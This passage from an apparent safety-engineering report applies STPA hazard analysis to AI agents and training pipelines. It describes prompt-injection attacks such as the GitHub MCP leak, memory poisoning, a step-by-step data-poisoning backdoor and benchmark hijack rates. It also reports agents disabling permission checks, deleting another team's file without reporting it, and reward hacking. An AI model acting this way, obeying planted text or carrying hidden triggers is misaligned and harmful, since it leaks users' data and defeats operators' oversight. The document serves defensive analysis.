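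The missing constraint is that data from a private repository must not go anywhere outsiders can read it unless the owner approves that particular transfer. Invariant Labs proposed a stricter and simpler rule that limits the agent to one repository per session. Software outside the model compares the repository named in each call with those in earlier calls and blocks the call if they differ. This would have stopped the attack at the fourth step, no matter how persuasive the planted text was. The rule also blocks legitimate work that spans two repositories, and it covers only the repository tools on its list. An agent that also had email could receive the planted instructions in one email and send out a repository's contents in another.

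The structure did include a safeguard, since Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that developers can avoid the leak by checking each action, but the researchers suspected that many users choose "always allow" and stop checking. Approval is a control action, so the analysis should also include the owner approving a publication without reading it.

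Neither the server nor any other tool had a bug. As heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, the server acts through the user's account, so the agent could read whatever the user could. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem on its own by patching the server. That August, GitHub (2025) added a scanner that checks tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access credentials. The scanner blocks a common way to leak passwords, but it would probably have let the salary through because a salary, unlike a credential, has no recognisable format.

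In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the software developer Willison attributes the leak to three conditions: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. The leak requires all three, so a designer can prevent it by removing any one.

### Poisoned memory and messages between agents

The one-repository rule resets with each session, but an agent's memory doesn't, so information can pass between repositories even when each session uses only one and passes the check. Suppose the agent reads a planted issue on Monday and saves a note based on it. On Thursday, the owner asks for work on a private repository, and the agent retrieves the note as part of its own records. By then the attacker's text is no longer on the screen, and the owner may have deleted the issue. Private data can also leak in the other direction if the agent saves it in a note on Thursday and opens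 the public repository on Friday.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams compromised agents in four ways within ten days that July, one of them through poisoned memory. An attack on memory adds an unsafe control action with no counterpart in the GitHub case: "the agent saves outside content as a standing instruction". This action is hard to spot because saving a note does no harm at the time. The process model goes wrong later, when the agent treats a stranger's instruction as its own conclusion or as something the user told it. A suitable constraint is that every note must keep a label identifying its original source, and that software outside the model must apply the same restrictions to the note as to that source. The constraint fails if the agent can rewrite the label while summarising the note.

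Messages between agents can also turn an injected instruction into an authentic command. In a team of agents, a coordinator has legitimate authority to give tasks to other agents. Suppose a research agent reads a poisoned web page and passes the page's instruction to the coordinator as a finding. The coordinator then tells a third agent to change some files. The third agent is right about who sent the order and about the coordinator's authority. An analyst who examines only the third agent's loop would find an authentic command from an authorised controller and miss the research agent's error two steps earlier.

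Digital signatures on the messages would therefore help against an impostor but not here, just as they don't help when a compromised lidar signs its own false data. The constraint must be that a message drawing on outside text carries no more authority than that text, however many agents have handled it. The coordinator could still use the finding, but an order to change files would need support from the user's request. Otherwise, one poisoned page could reach every agent in the network. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on worms, which are prompt injections that copy themselves from agent to agent.

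### A question-answering system for military planners

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, analysed a language-model system before most such systems had tools to act with. *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) considers a system that answers questions about military planning orders. A single order can run to more than 100 pages, so the system might save staff time. Plenty of advice, metrics and tools for AI safety already existed, and the analysis aimed to find out which of them mattered for this use.

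The system first passes a question to an *embedding model*, which turns text into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A retrieval agent uses these numbers to find relevant records, and a language model writes an answer from those records. Questions and answers pass through a remote interface, and a human oversees the output. The example loss is a planning decision based on faulty information, and the hazard that can lead to it is a wrong answer from the system. Schulker used plain STPA and listed 17 unsafe control actions.

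| Part | Unsafe control actions, with Schulker's numbers |
|---|---|
| Embedding model | Represents the text wrongly (1), too late (2) or not at all (3) |
| Retrieval agent | Misses relevant records that exist (4); returns irrelevant records (5); returns records too late (6) or not at all (7) |
| Language model | Gives a non-factual response (8); responds too late (9) or not at all (10); gives information that it is not intended to share (11) |
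| Remote interface | Does not pass input to the system (12) |
| System as a whole | Gives unauthorised people access (13); responds too late (14); does not pass output to the interface (15); gives responses that are hard to use (17) |
| Human | Does not oversee the output (16) |

Schulker then compared this list with the classes of metrics that researchers used for language models. Some metrics had no bearing on the losses, and the research literature did not help to measure "cyber and information security risks". That phrase appears to refer to items 11 to 13 on the list, two of which concern information reaching the wrong people. A developer who had picked a model by its published scores would have known how often it got facts right, but not how readily it disclosed information it should withhold.

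The list is more useful as a checklist for metrics than as a finished STPA. The *Handbook* requires each entry to state the situation that makes the behaviour hazardous, and most of these don't. "Too late" could mean two seconds or two days, depending on when the staff have to issue their order. The list also has no entry for an attacker's instructions. A paragraph planted in one planning order could cause numbers 4, 5, 8 and 11, but an analyst would have to discover that in the next step, when searching for causes. The system in Schulker's example can't act on its own answers, so at worst it gives a bad answer or reveals something.

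### What researchers can measure now

In an October 2025 podcast from the Software Engineering Institute, Schulker and Matthew Walsh discussed using STPA to assure AI systems. According to the episode description, even a language model running on an organisation's own computers is vulnerable to adversarial prompts that someone has left on the internet for the system's search tool to find. Hosting the model privately protects the weights and the user's questions, but it doesn't stop outside content from reaching the model.

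Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition with the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models through emails, code, web pages and similar material. They succeeded 8,648 times, and at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. Dziemian and colleagues point out that users mostly see that reply, because the full log of tool calls is too long to inspect. In the control structure, the hijacked model therefore writes the user's main feedback. Similarly, the user of an insulin app gets unreliable feedback when the screen shows the false reading that misled the model.

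The competition made attacks easier in one way, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound for attacks within a single turn. But the success rate per attempt can understate the danger from someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, 200 independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

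Real attempts aren't independent. In February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in VentureBeat, a single attempt on an agent that operated a screen succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time. If every attempt had had the same chance, about 25 would have made success almost certain, so some scenarios evidently resisted nearly every attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1 per cent. In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. The danger therefore depends on the whole control structure, as an STPA analyst would expect, so a single score for the model can mislead.

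Newer models do much better. The Decoder reports that attackers using up to 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0 per cent against its successor, Opus 5. In browser-agent tests, Opus 5 withstood all 129 scenarios. But if those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true attack success rate of 2 per cent would still produce this result about one time in 14. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on the external benchmark.

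OpenAI's results show that its models are still more vulnerable to injection through outside content than to direct injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model scored 99.99 per cent against direct injection and 97.13 per cent against injection through outside content. If the scores are shares of attacks resisted, about one in 35 attacks through outside content succeeds, compared with one in 10,000 direct attacks. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* described the same pattern in an earlier model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

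Most of these low figures come from the models' developers. PromptArmor, a company with the opposite commercial interest, maintains a benchmark of long office tasks, and its *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's competition may be the best check on both sides, because outsiders design the attacks and keep updating them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the competition between late 2025 and August 2026, with government institutes and the major developers as partners.

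These tests have filled much of the gap that Schulker found. INFUSE alone has 11 attack scenarios in which an agent leaks data and 12 in which it gives someone extra privileges, for example by creating an administrator account. These two groups correspond fairly well to items 11 and 13 in Schulker's list. But a military staff can't learn from these tests how its system would behave with its own documents, users and permissions. Analysts still have to use STPA to select the tests that matter for a particular system. The Software Engineering Institute (2026) now presents STPA in its webcasts as a method for the safety and security of AI systems.

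### Analysing the tool that does the analysis

Language models now also draft hazard analyses, as SAMD does for medical devices. An error in the draft may remain in the design that the analysis was meant to protect, but researchers had examined these tools much less than the systems the tools analyse. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) therefore applied STPA to their own drafting tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, which they call "meta-STPA".

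The tool reads a description of a system and produces an analysis of the system's losses, hazards, control structure, unsafe control actions and constraints. The tool's own control structure has five controllers.

- The language model generates the content.
- The validator layer checks the result for faults such as vague constraints.
- The voting harness compares the results of several models.
- The export gate blocks PDF and email versions of an analysis that fails its checks.
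- The on-call engineer can override the gate.

Tetteh and colleagues applied the four types of unsafe control action to these controllers' actions. Several of the hazards they found are record-keeping failures, such as an unlogged model call or a model version that changed without notice. Another is emailing a report while errors remain.

The most relevant hazard here is a tampered system description that steers the analysis. Like a GitHub issue, the description is outside content. Suppose a supplier sends a description of a brake system that includes an instruction to treat the hydraulic pump as out of scope. The analysis tool might then produce an analysis that looks complete but omits the pump. The engineer reading it would have to notice an omission, which is harder than noticing an error. The damage would also appear much later, and in the brake system rather than in the tool.

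The work produced a set of principles for the tool, which Tetteh and colleagues call a constitution. It has 21 "Tool Principles" about what the tool writes.

| Subject | What the tool must do |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Cover every control action; include hazards from interactions; apply all four types |
| Accuracy | State its confidence and evidence; invent no standards; claim no regulatory approval |
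| Specificity | Make constraints measurable; suggest how to verify them; name who is responsible |
| Limits | Call the analysis incomplete; list assumptions and gaps; recommend expert review |
| Consistency | Keep one format; answer rephrased questions alike; disclose settings that affect repeatability |
| Confidentiality | Keep sessions separate; leave out unnecessary operational details |
| Work with the engineer | Ask for review; invite challenges; ask about ambiguities; confirm the scope |

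The other eight, the "Meta-Safety Principles", govern the software around the model. The tool must log every model call and record each run's inputs and settings, the exact model version, and the constitution in force. By default it must store hashes (short fingerprints of a text) instead of the full text. When models vote, it must match their findings by meaning, and it must hold back any export until the validators have run. It must also treat the system description as data, ignore any instructions inside it, and report them to the engineer.

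The paper presents all 29 hazards as derived from the analysis, although it explains the derivation of only these eight. To test whether the hazards follow from the tool's design, Tetteh and colleagues had models analyse the tool and searched the results for keywords. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered all eight, and 18 of the other 21. This is weak evidence, because both models' instructions included the full constitution, which asks them to raise these hazards. In a better test without the constitution, two weaker models covered six of the eight in one run and an average of 4.7 over three runs. Judging by keywords alone, most of the eight do seem to come from the design itself. No safety engineers have independently scored the results.

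The principle about tampered descriptions has the weakest enforcement because resistance to injection depends largely on the model, whereas a log or an export gate is ordinary code that works whatever the model writes. The tool records a hash of the description, which reveals later changes but not tampering by the supplier before the file was sent. Tetteh and colleagues also gave the tool 20 adversarial requests, some with injected instructions in the description. Adding the Tool Principles raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. Adding the other eight to a constitution that already contained the 21 made no significant difference. Logging could hardly affect such a score, but resistance to injection could, so there is still no good evidence that the principle about tampered descriptions works.

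### Whether a list of control actions can be complete

The tool creates one slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or explain why none applies. A tampered description therefore can't make the model skip a slot. But the list is complete only for the control structure that the model drew, and two models analysing the same tool drew different ones. Claude Opus 4.8 filled 156 slots, which means 39 control actions at four types each. Claude Sonnet 4 produced 224 unsafe control actions, which requires at least 56 control actions.

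The objection for agents is that no diagram can stay accurate for long. Autobrake's designers know in advance that it can apply or release the brakes, but an agent chooses its steps as it works, and its builders may never have thought of them. An agent with 20 tools has 3.2 million possible sequences of five steps. The GitHub leak was dangerous because of its sequence of steps, any one of which the owner might have wanted at another time.

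The usual reply is that an agent can affect the world only through its tools, so the analyst can list the tools instead of every plan the model might come up with. The analyst also doesn't need 3.2 million rows for the sequences of tool calls, because most of the differences between them don't affect the hazard. A leak depends on whether the agent can send data out and what it has already read. Willison's three conditions give four situations for the control action "publish".

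| Has the agent read private data? | Has it read text from outsiders? | Publishing without specific approval |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Cannot leak private data |
| No | Yes | Cannot leak private data, but may spread the outsider's text |
| Yes | No | May leak through a mistake |
| Yes | Yes | May leak on an attacker's orders |

The table applies to any plan the agent might choose, if "read" includes reading from memory and from other agents' messages. Software outside the model can track both answers and block the call. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) develops enforced rules of this kind for a calendar agent.

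How useful it is to list an agent's control actions depends on its tools. In INFUSE, the agent had a single tool, which ran any shell command. Its list of control actions has one entry, "run a command", which is complete but nearly useless because it covers reading a file, erasing a disk and emailing a password. Nguyen and colleagues tested 19 models with this setup on 40 tasks, and planted instructions compromised 19.6 per cent of runs on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2 per cent, but a spending limit cut its runs short, so the figure isn't evidence of robustness.

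They then repeated 456 of the successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents with more structured tools. Only 102 (22.4 per cent) succeeded again. This gives the reply some support, but the structured tools may not explain the whole drop. The commercial agents differ from the test agent in other ways, and they too can run shell commands. GPT-4o-mini completed about a fifth of its real tasks in Claude Code and fewer in Codex CLI, so it may sometimes have failed at the attacker's task for the same reason. Some attacks might also have failed on a second try with the original tool.

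A designer can strengthen the reply by replacing a general tool with several narrow ones. "Run a command" might become "run the project's tests", "edit a file in this folder" and "open a pull request", each of which an analyst can examine with the four types of unsafe control action. The agent becomes somewhat less useful, because nobody can foresee every command a programmer will need. An organisation might accept that loss for an agent that reads strangers' messages, but not for one that works on an isolated copy of the code.

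The analyst's list of control actions becomes incomplete if the agent can add to it, for example by installing software, connecting to a new server or starting another agent. Anthropic's system card describes very rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 started subagents with permission checks disabled to finish a user's task, without an attacker involved. Any action that adds a tool, a permission or an agent therefore needs its own row in the table of unsafe control actions, and the constraint on it must be in software that the agent cannot change.

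## The training pipeline as a control structure that can be attacked

Software around an agent can block a dangerous command, but the model's tendency to issue that command may come from its training, which an analysis of the running system seldom covers. Suppose a car's network reads a 30 km/h sign as 80 whenever the sign has a green sticker on it. The analyst can identify the unsafe control action, which is accelerating in a 30 zone, and the false estimate that led to it. By following the diagram back from the network to the camera and the sign, the analyst can also find the sticker, but not why it has this effect, because the cause is in the training images.

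To find such causes, the analyst has to draw a second control structure, for development.

### Development redrawn as control

Most of the controllers in this second structure are people. Their process models are their beliefs about the data or the trained network, and their feedback is mostly test results.

| Controller | Typical command | Feedback | A belief that may be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
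| Data collector | Accept or reject a batch of examples | Spot checks | The examples are genuine |
| Labeller | Attach a label to an example | Agreement with other labellers | The instructions cover this case |
| Trainer | Start a training run with chosen data and settings | Error rates during training | This is the dataset that the team approved |
| Evaluator | Pass or fail the model | Test results | The tests cover the situations that matter |
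| Release manager | Release, hold back or withdraw the model | The evaluator's report; incidents in use | A model that passed is safe to release |

These commands give people less control than a brake command does. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied plain STPA to a sepsis alarm for premature babies, an insulin controller and an image generator. They observe that developers control the data and the design, but not what the model learns from them. Trainers can't reliably predict what a run will produce and have to find out afterwards, mostly from tests, so any gap in the tests leaves a gap in their main feedback.

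In *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (2023), Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues drew two control structures for a police facial recognition system, one for its operation and one for its development. The recognition algorithm sits at the bottom of both. The development team controls three phases: framing the problem and choosing data, building the model, and deploying and auditing it. Their plain STPA identified 21 hazardous states and 32 unsafe control actions. In one of these actions, the team does not define success metrics that cover social and ethical effects, which can contribute to a wrongful arrest warrant. They worked from patents, testimony and public documentation, so their diagram is a reconstruction of how a company developing such a system might work.

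A control structure that shows the development team as a single box is too coarse for security, because it hides the handovers where someone could tamper with the work. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) drew a more detailed structure for an image generator's training data, in which one team sets the requirements, a product team designs the filters, and an automated filter applies them. They derived 22 unsafe control actions from four control actions. In one of these, the requirements reach the product team too late for it to build the filters. A component-by-component analysis of the same process identified many bad filters but not the late requirements.

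The 2024 study found another weak handover. Model developers often use data that a different group collected at a different time, and they have no channel back to that group. This helps an attacker, because the person who might recognise a strange picture never hears that the model is behaving strangely. However, none of these three studies includes an attacker.

### Parada's thesis and the MIT system model

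*A Systems Theory Approach to Cybersecuring a Supervised Machine Learning System* (Parada, 2023), an MIT thesis, starts from attackers and applies STPA-Sec to supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Its analysis and recommendations are general, so they apply to a wide range of projects. But the losses depend on what a model is for, so each project still has to define its own losses and decide which unsafe commands matter most.

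*Cybersecurity Management of AI/ML Applications* (Shukla, Wrenn and Pearlson, 2020), a paper from MIT's Sloan School of Management, describes the parts of a machine-learning system. A learning algorithm uses training and validation data to produce a model. An inference step turns the model's output into a recommendation or an action, and the results return as new training data. The paper names five places to attack: the data, the software, the communication links, the people, and the surroundings, such as the cloud service that hosts the system.

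The return of results as training data matters most for a control structure, because it gives some users a second role. In one of the paper's examples, a system suggests diagnoses and learns from the one the doctor accepts. By accepting a diagnosis, the doctor both decides how to treat the patient and labels a training example. An attacker who steals a doctor's login could therefore train the model on false diagnoses without reaching the developer's network. An analyst who drew operation and development separately, with no arrow between them, would miss this route.

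The follow-up, *Cybersecurity Management of AI Systems* (Shukla, Parada and Pearlson, 2021), reports 20 interviews at 15 organisations. Interviewees found it hard to tell a valid output from a hacked one, because companies often buy these systems to find unexpected patterns. A surprising result is therefore ambiguous feedback for a release manager. It could be a discovery or a sign of tampering, and the model provides no explanation that would show which.

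### What DeepSTPA adds

Qi and colleagues proposed DeepSTPA, an extension of STPA, after finding that few studies modelled development. It is a safety method and does not model an attacker. It keeps the steps of STPA but expands the control structure in two directions.

The life-cycle direction adds control loops for data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. Because the stages are connected, an analyst who finds a problem in the deployed system can trace it back to a developer's decision. The other direction represents the network's layers as separate boxes, each processing the output of the one before. DeepSTPA also divides the second type of unsafe control action, a command that is hazardous when given, into "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed" commands.

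Qi and colleagues tried it on an emergency braking system whose network had learned when to brake by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a program tries actions in a simulator and learns from numerical rewards, so developers prepare a reward function and driving scenarios instead of a labelled dataset. The paper analyses five unsafe control actions.

| Number | Unsafe control action | Place in the structure |
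|---|---|---|
| 1 | A developer designs an incomplete reward function | Preparation |
| 2 | A developer chooses wrong training settings | Training |
| 3 | The braking component does not give the correct signal | Operation |
| 4 | A layer scans its input too coarsely and extracts too little information | Inside the network |
| 5 | The network's estimate of the best action's value differs from the true value | Inside the network |

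Ordinary STPA of the running car would find only number 3. Numbers 1 and 2 are useful additions because each identifies a person, a decision and a way the decision could go wrong. For example, the car could learn to stop all the time if its reward function penalises collisions but not needless braking.

Numbers 4 and 5 would fit better among the causes of number 3, because they are not commands. The remedies that Qi and colleagues derive for number 5, such as varying the training data and replaying past experience, are standard techniques. An engineer who builds such systems would probably use them without an STPA.

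As one remedy, the paper recommends a training strategy in which the program usually takes the best action it knows but sometimes tries another at random. In the paper's control structure, the network's output layer also chooses actions under a policy of this kind. The paper doesn't discuss the danger of leaving random exploration on after release. Random braking is useful in a simulator but dangerous on a motorway, so the table should have a separate row for "releases the braking model with random exploration still switched on".

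In their own ratings, Qi and colleagues judge DeepSTPA "comprehensive" at finding hazards and causes, and STPA "partial". They also rate DeepSTPA as slower and more difficult. They acknowledge that its more complete results are unsurprising, since a larger diagram contains more control actions and so yields more unsafe ones. They do not report how much longer the analysis took or whether it prevented any failure in a working system. The case study shows that analysts can extend STPA into development, but not whether the benefits justify the extra work.

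The life-cycle loops are easy to adapt for security, because an attacker can cause on purpose what DeepSTPA treats as human error.

| Stage | An accidental cause | A hostile cause |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | A developer forgets a goal in the reward function | Someone edits the function so that late braking costs nothing |
| Training | A developer picks unsuitable settings | Someone inserts false trials into the stored experience that the network learns from |
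| Evaluation | The test plan omits a traffic situation | Someone who knows the test plan plants a fault that appears only outside it |
| Deployment | A technician installs an old version | Someone swaps the model file after it has passed |

The layer diagram is less useful against poisoning, because a poisoned network can have the same layers and settings as a clean one and differ only in its weights. The two networks then have identical diagrams.

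### One poisoned batch from purchase to road

Shukla, Wrenn and Pearlson cite an attack on a car's rain-removal model that shows poisoning can be selective. The model removes raindrops from the image, and the car misreads a speed limit sign only under certain conditions. The car with the sticker problem can illustrate how such an attack passes through the whole control structure.

1. A carmaker buys 100,000 labelled pictures of road signs. An attacker at the labelling contractor has added a green sticker to 300 pictures of 30 km/h signs and changed their labels to 80. The data lead inspects 200 random pictures, finds nothing wrong and accepts the batch. A check of that size would miss all 300 more than half the time.
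2. The trainer uses the batch to train the next version of the sign reader, which learns that a green sticker means 80.
3. The evaluator tests the model on 10,000 pictures that the company took itself. None of them shows a sticker. The model gets 99.6 per cent right and passes.
4. The release manager sends the model to every car.
5. Months later, the attacker puts a green sticker on a 30 sign outside a school, and a passing car speeds up.

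Each level of the structure has its own unsafe control action.

| Controller | Unsafe control action | False belief behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Data lead | Accepts a batch that contains deliberately mislabelled pictures | The labels are honest |
| Trainer | Trains the next version on that batch | Approved data is clean data |
| Evaluator | Passes a model that misreads signs with a sticker | A high score means that the model reads signs reliably |
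| Release manager | Releases that model to cars on the road | The evaluator would have found a serious fault |
| Speed controller in the car | Accelerates towards 80 km/h in a 30 zone | The limit is 80 |

The unsafe control action in each row is part of the loss scenario for the one in the row below. An analyst can therefore start at the bottom, with the accelerating car, and work upwards, asking at each level who gave the command that made the unsafe action possible and what feedback would have stopped them.

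The evaluator's feedback fails because a score is an average. Even if one test picture had shown a sticker, misreading it would have lowered the score by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Shukla, Wrenn and Pearlson note that developers often hold back part of the training data for validation, but testing on more of the purchased pictures would be worse. A tenth of this batch would contain about 30 poisoned pictures, all with the label 80, so the test would count the model's dangerous answer as correct. The evaluator needs labels from an independent source and tests based on the last row of the table, such as 30 signs that are dirty, damaged or covered in stickers.

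The company can prevent the crash without fixing every row. A car that compares each sign with the speed limit on its map, and obeys the lower one, would not accelerate outside the school no matter what the network had learned. Systems without a second source of information depend much more on the people higher up in the table.

### Commands that take effect months later

Autobrake's commands take effect almost at once, so feedback showing a bad result can prompt a correction. If the data lead accepts a poisoned batch in January and it causes a car to speed up in September, the accident report will probably go to the team responsible for the cars, and the data lead may have left the company by then.

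Reversing the command doesn't undo its effect either, because deleting the batch in September leaves the trained network unchanged. The company has to know which models were trained on the batch, withdraw them and train replacements, which is possible only if somebody kept records from the start. Withdrawing a model is therefore a control action that can itself go wrong, for example by coming too late or covering only some of the affected cars.

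Long delays also allow the system to change while an old decision stays in force. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon describe a class of loss scenarios in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace the existing safeguards. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses plain STPA and two related methods to study a generic AI company whose engineers use a coding agent internally, and it describes one such scenario. When the company upgrades the agent's model, the agent's behaviour changes overnight, but the monitoring keeps the settings that suited the old model. The unsafe control action is releasing the new model before anyone has recalibrated the monitoring, which can be dangerous even if neither the model nor the monitoring fails.

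Carlucci and colleagues also looked for the controllers in the safety frameworks and laws that they combined into one description. Four kinds of control action had no named controller, including pausing or restricting a model and assessing catastrophic risk. The description named someone who could widen a model's deployment but nobody who could narrow it. These gaps are in public documents, and companies may well have assigned controllers without disclosing them. But when no controller is named, an outside analyst has nobody to ask what feedback the controller receives.

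In another scenario from Carlucci and colleagues, the agent writes code and tests, engineers merge them, and the agent later reads them as context for its next task. Over months, the tests that should catch the agent's mistakes come to reflect its own judgement. The scenario does not require an attacker, but if someone had poisoned the agent's model, the lenient tests it wrote could remain in the codebase after the company replaced the model. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, so they could not check whether any of this happens in practice.

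### Models that arrive already trained

Many teams never see most of the pipeline that produced their model. In the 2021 interviews, participants told Shukla and colleagues that developers rarely start from scratch and that third-party models and training sets are standard. One interviewee worried that they could not tell whether someone had manipulated a downloaded model. Plexal and Oxford University's cyber security centre GCSCC (2026) likewise found that deploying organisations increasingly rely on models and libraries they do not directly control, which makes the origin of these components hard to trace.

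Such a project often has a small pipeline of its own for *fine-tuning*, training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), organisations typically collect examples of instructions and good responses through crowdsourcing or open-source communities. This material is hard to vet, so an attacker can mix in examples that plant a hidden trigger.

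Fine-tuning on clean examples does not reliably remove a trigger already in the model. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) cites research in which poisoning as little as 0.1 per cent of the data had effects that lasted through extensive fine-tuning. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) reports that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs does not necessarily grow with the model or the dataset, so the share needed in a large dataset may be even smaller. If 300 poisoned examples were enough in a dataset of 100 million, a random check of 10,000 examples would miss them all 97 per cent of the time.

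No published STPA-Sec analysis seems to follow a pretrained model from its supplier, through fine-tuning, to a loss in use. The nearest case is a plain STPA in Hong, Timperley and Kästner's *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025). It examines an app that recommends hiking trails using a third-party language model, and treats changing the model's version as a control action. The change is unsafe if the data scientists make it too late, or if they upgrade without a thorough analysis, for example because they trust the new version too much.

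A new model version may contain a trigger that the old one lacked and that attackers can exploit. Refusing every update is not a safe default either, because attackers may already know of a weakness in the old version. A provider may also alter a hosted model without changing its name. The app's behaviour then changes even though nobody on its team has issued a command, so a table that lists only the team's commands will omit this change.

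Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o in their analysis, which produced 1,159 hazards for this one app. They merged these into 50, still several times the seven to ten that the *Handbook* recommends. Some of the 50 describe missing features, such as a central dashboard, rather than dangerous states. Hong and colleagues admit that the work quickly became unmanageable. A language model can evidently fill in a table with little effort from the analyst, but it can't supply feedback that a supplier doesn't disclose.

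For a pretrained model, the analyst can draw the supplier's data collectors and trainers as controllers outside the system boundary. The project can constrain its own commands, which include adopting the model, fine-tuning it, connecting it to tools and replacing it, but it can't constrain the supplier's controllers unless a contract allows it. "The team adopts a model that contains a hidden trigger" belongs in the table even if the team has no test that would reveal one. The next command to examine is the one that gives the model access to accounts or machinery, because the team can limit the harm a hidden trigger could do without knowing whether one exists.

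## Whether the model's own objectives are a threat source

A hidden trigger needs somebody to plant it and somebody to set it off, but an AI agent can also act against its operators when no outsider has tampered with its training data, its tools or anything it reads. An STPA-Sec analyst then has to decide whether to record the cause as a flawed control algorithm, like a badly written braking rule, as an insider threat, like an employee who uses legitimate access against the company, or as both.

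Whether analysts treat the model's own objectives as a threat source affects which safeguards they rely on. Engineers who repair a flawed algorithm normally trust the diagnostics it produces, but a model suspected of pursuing its own objectives might falsify them, so analysts need checks that are independent of the model.

### Four explanations for one deleted file

For Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, researchers measured how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several programming teams share. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

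One example of an unsafe control action is "the agent deletes a file that another team is using". This description doesn't specify the cause, and an analyst could write at least four loss scenarios for it.

| Cause | What might have happened | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The agent misread the records and took the file for an unused one | Clearer records |
| Hijacking by an outsider | The agent obeyed a planted note, which is prompt injection | Removing the note |
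| Gaming the measure of success | The agent's score depended only on the space it freed | A score that also counts damage to other teams |
| Steady pursuit of an unwanted goal | The agent works to hinder the other team, in this task and in others | None of these changes |

The last column can also be used to test which cause is at work. If the agent stops deleting such files once the records are clear, the cause was probably an error. If its behaviour follows each change to the score, it was gaming the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. A steady goal is the hardest to establish, because it has to be shown to persist when the information, the instructions and the score change.

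Users' everyday complaints about agents seldom suggest that the agent has a steady goal. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. A language model labelled 43.4 per cent of them as overeagerness and 6.0 per cent as reward hacking. But nobody has verified the reports, and another 43.1 per cent were labelled "other misalignment", which could cover almost any kind of misbehaviour.

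### The argument for leaving objectives out

An analyst who wants to ignore the model's objectives can argue as follows.

1. STPA-Sec derives its constraints from losses, not from attackers.
2. The constraint is the same whatever the motive behind the unsafe action.
3. Knowing the motive therefore adds nothing to the analysis.

The argument for leaving out motive is appealing because the agent must not delete a file in use, whether it misread the records or was gaming its score. The analyst also doesn't have to determine the motive, which nobody can do by reading a model's weights. Young and Leveson used similar reasoning about outside attackers.

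Constraints come from losses, but in the fourth step the analyst also looks for causes, including adversaries. An analyst who leaves out the model's objectives because they don't change the constraint would have to leave out human attackers for the same reason, and the analysis would then be plain STPA.

The constraint is the same whether an agent makes an error or games its score, but it has to be enforced differently. Requiring the agent to confirm that a file is unused before deleting it helps against error because it makes the agent check again. An agent that is gaming its score can give the confirmation without checking. Autobrake's two touchdown sensors have a similar weakness against an attacker who can reach both.

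The argument is therefore right about what the system has to guarantee, but it doesn't show that one safeguard will serve against every cause.

### The argument for including them

The opposing argument concerns what operators can learn about the model.

1. An adversary adapts to constraints, and a fault does not.
2. Some models behave differently when they are being tested.
3. Operators therefore can't trust feedback from such a model as they could trust feedback from a faulty part.

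Models adapt to constraints, at least to written ones. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 per cent with the ordinary instructions to 8.5 per cent with the strictest, and the remaining cheating shifted towards a different kind of shortcut. A mechanical fault, such as a leaking valve, doesn't adapt to a repair in this way. Four models cheated more after a warning, but the 1,518 runs amount to one per combination of model, task and instructions, so a change in a single model could easily be chance.

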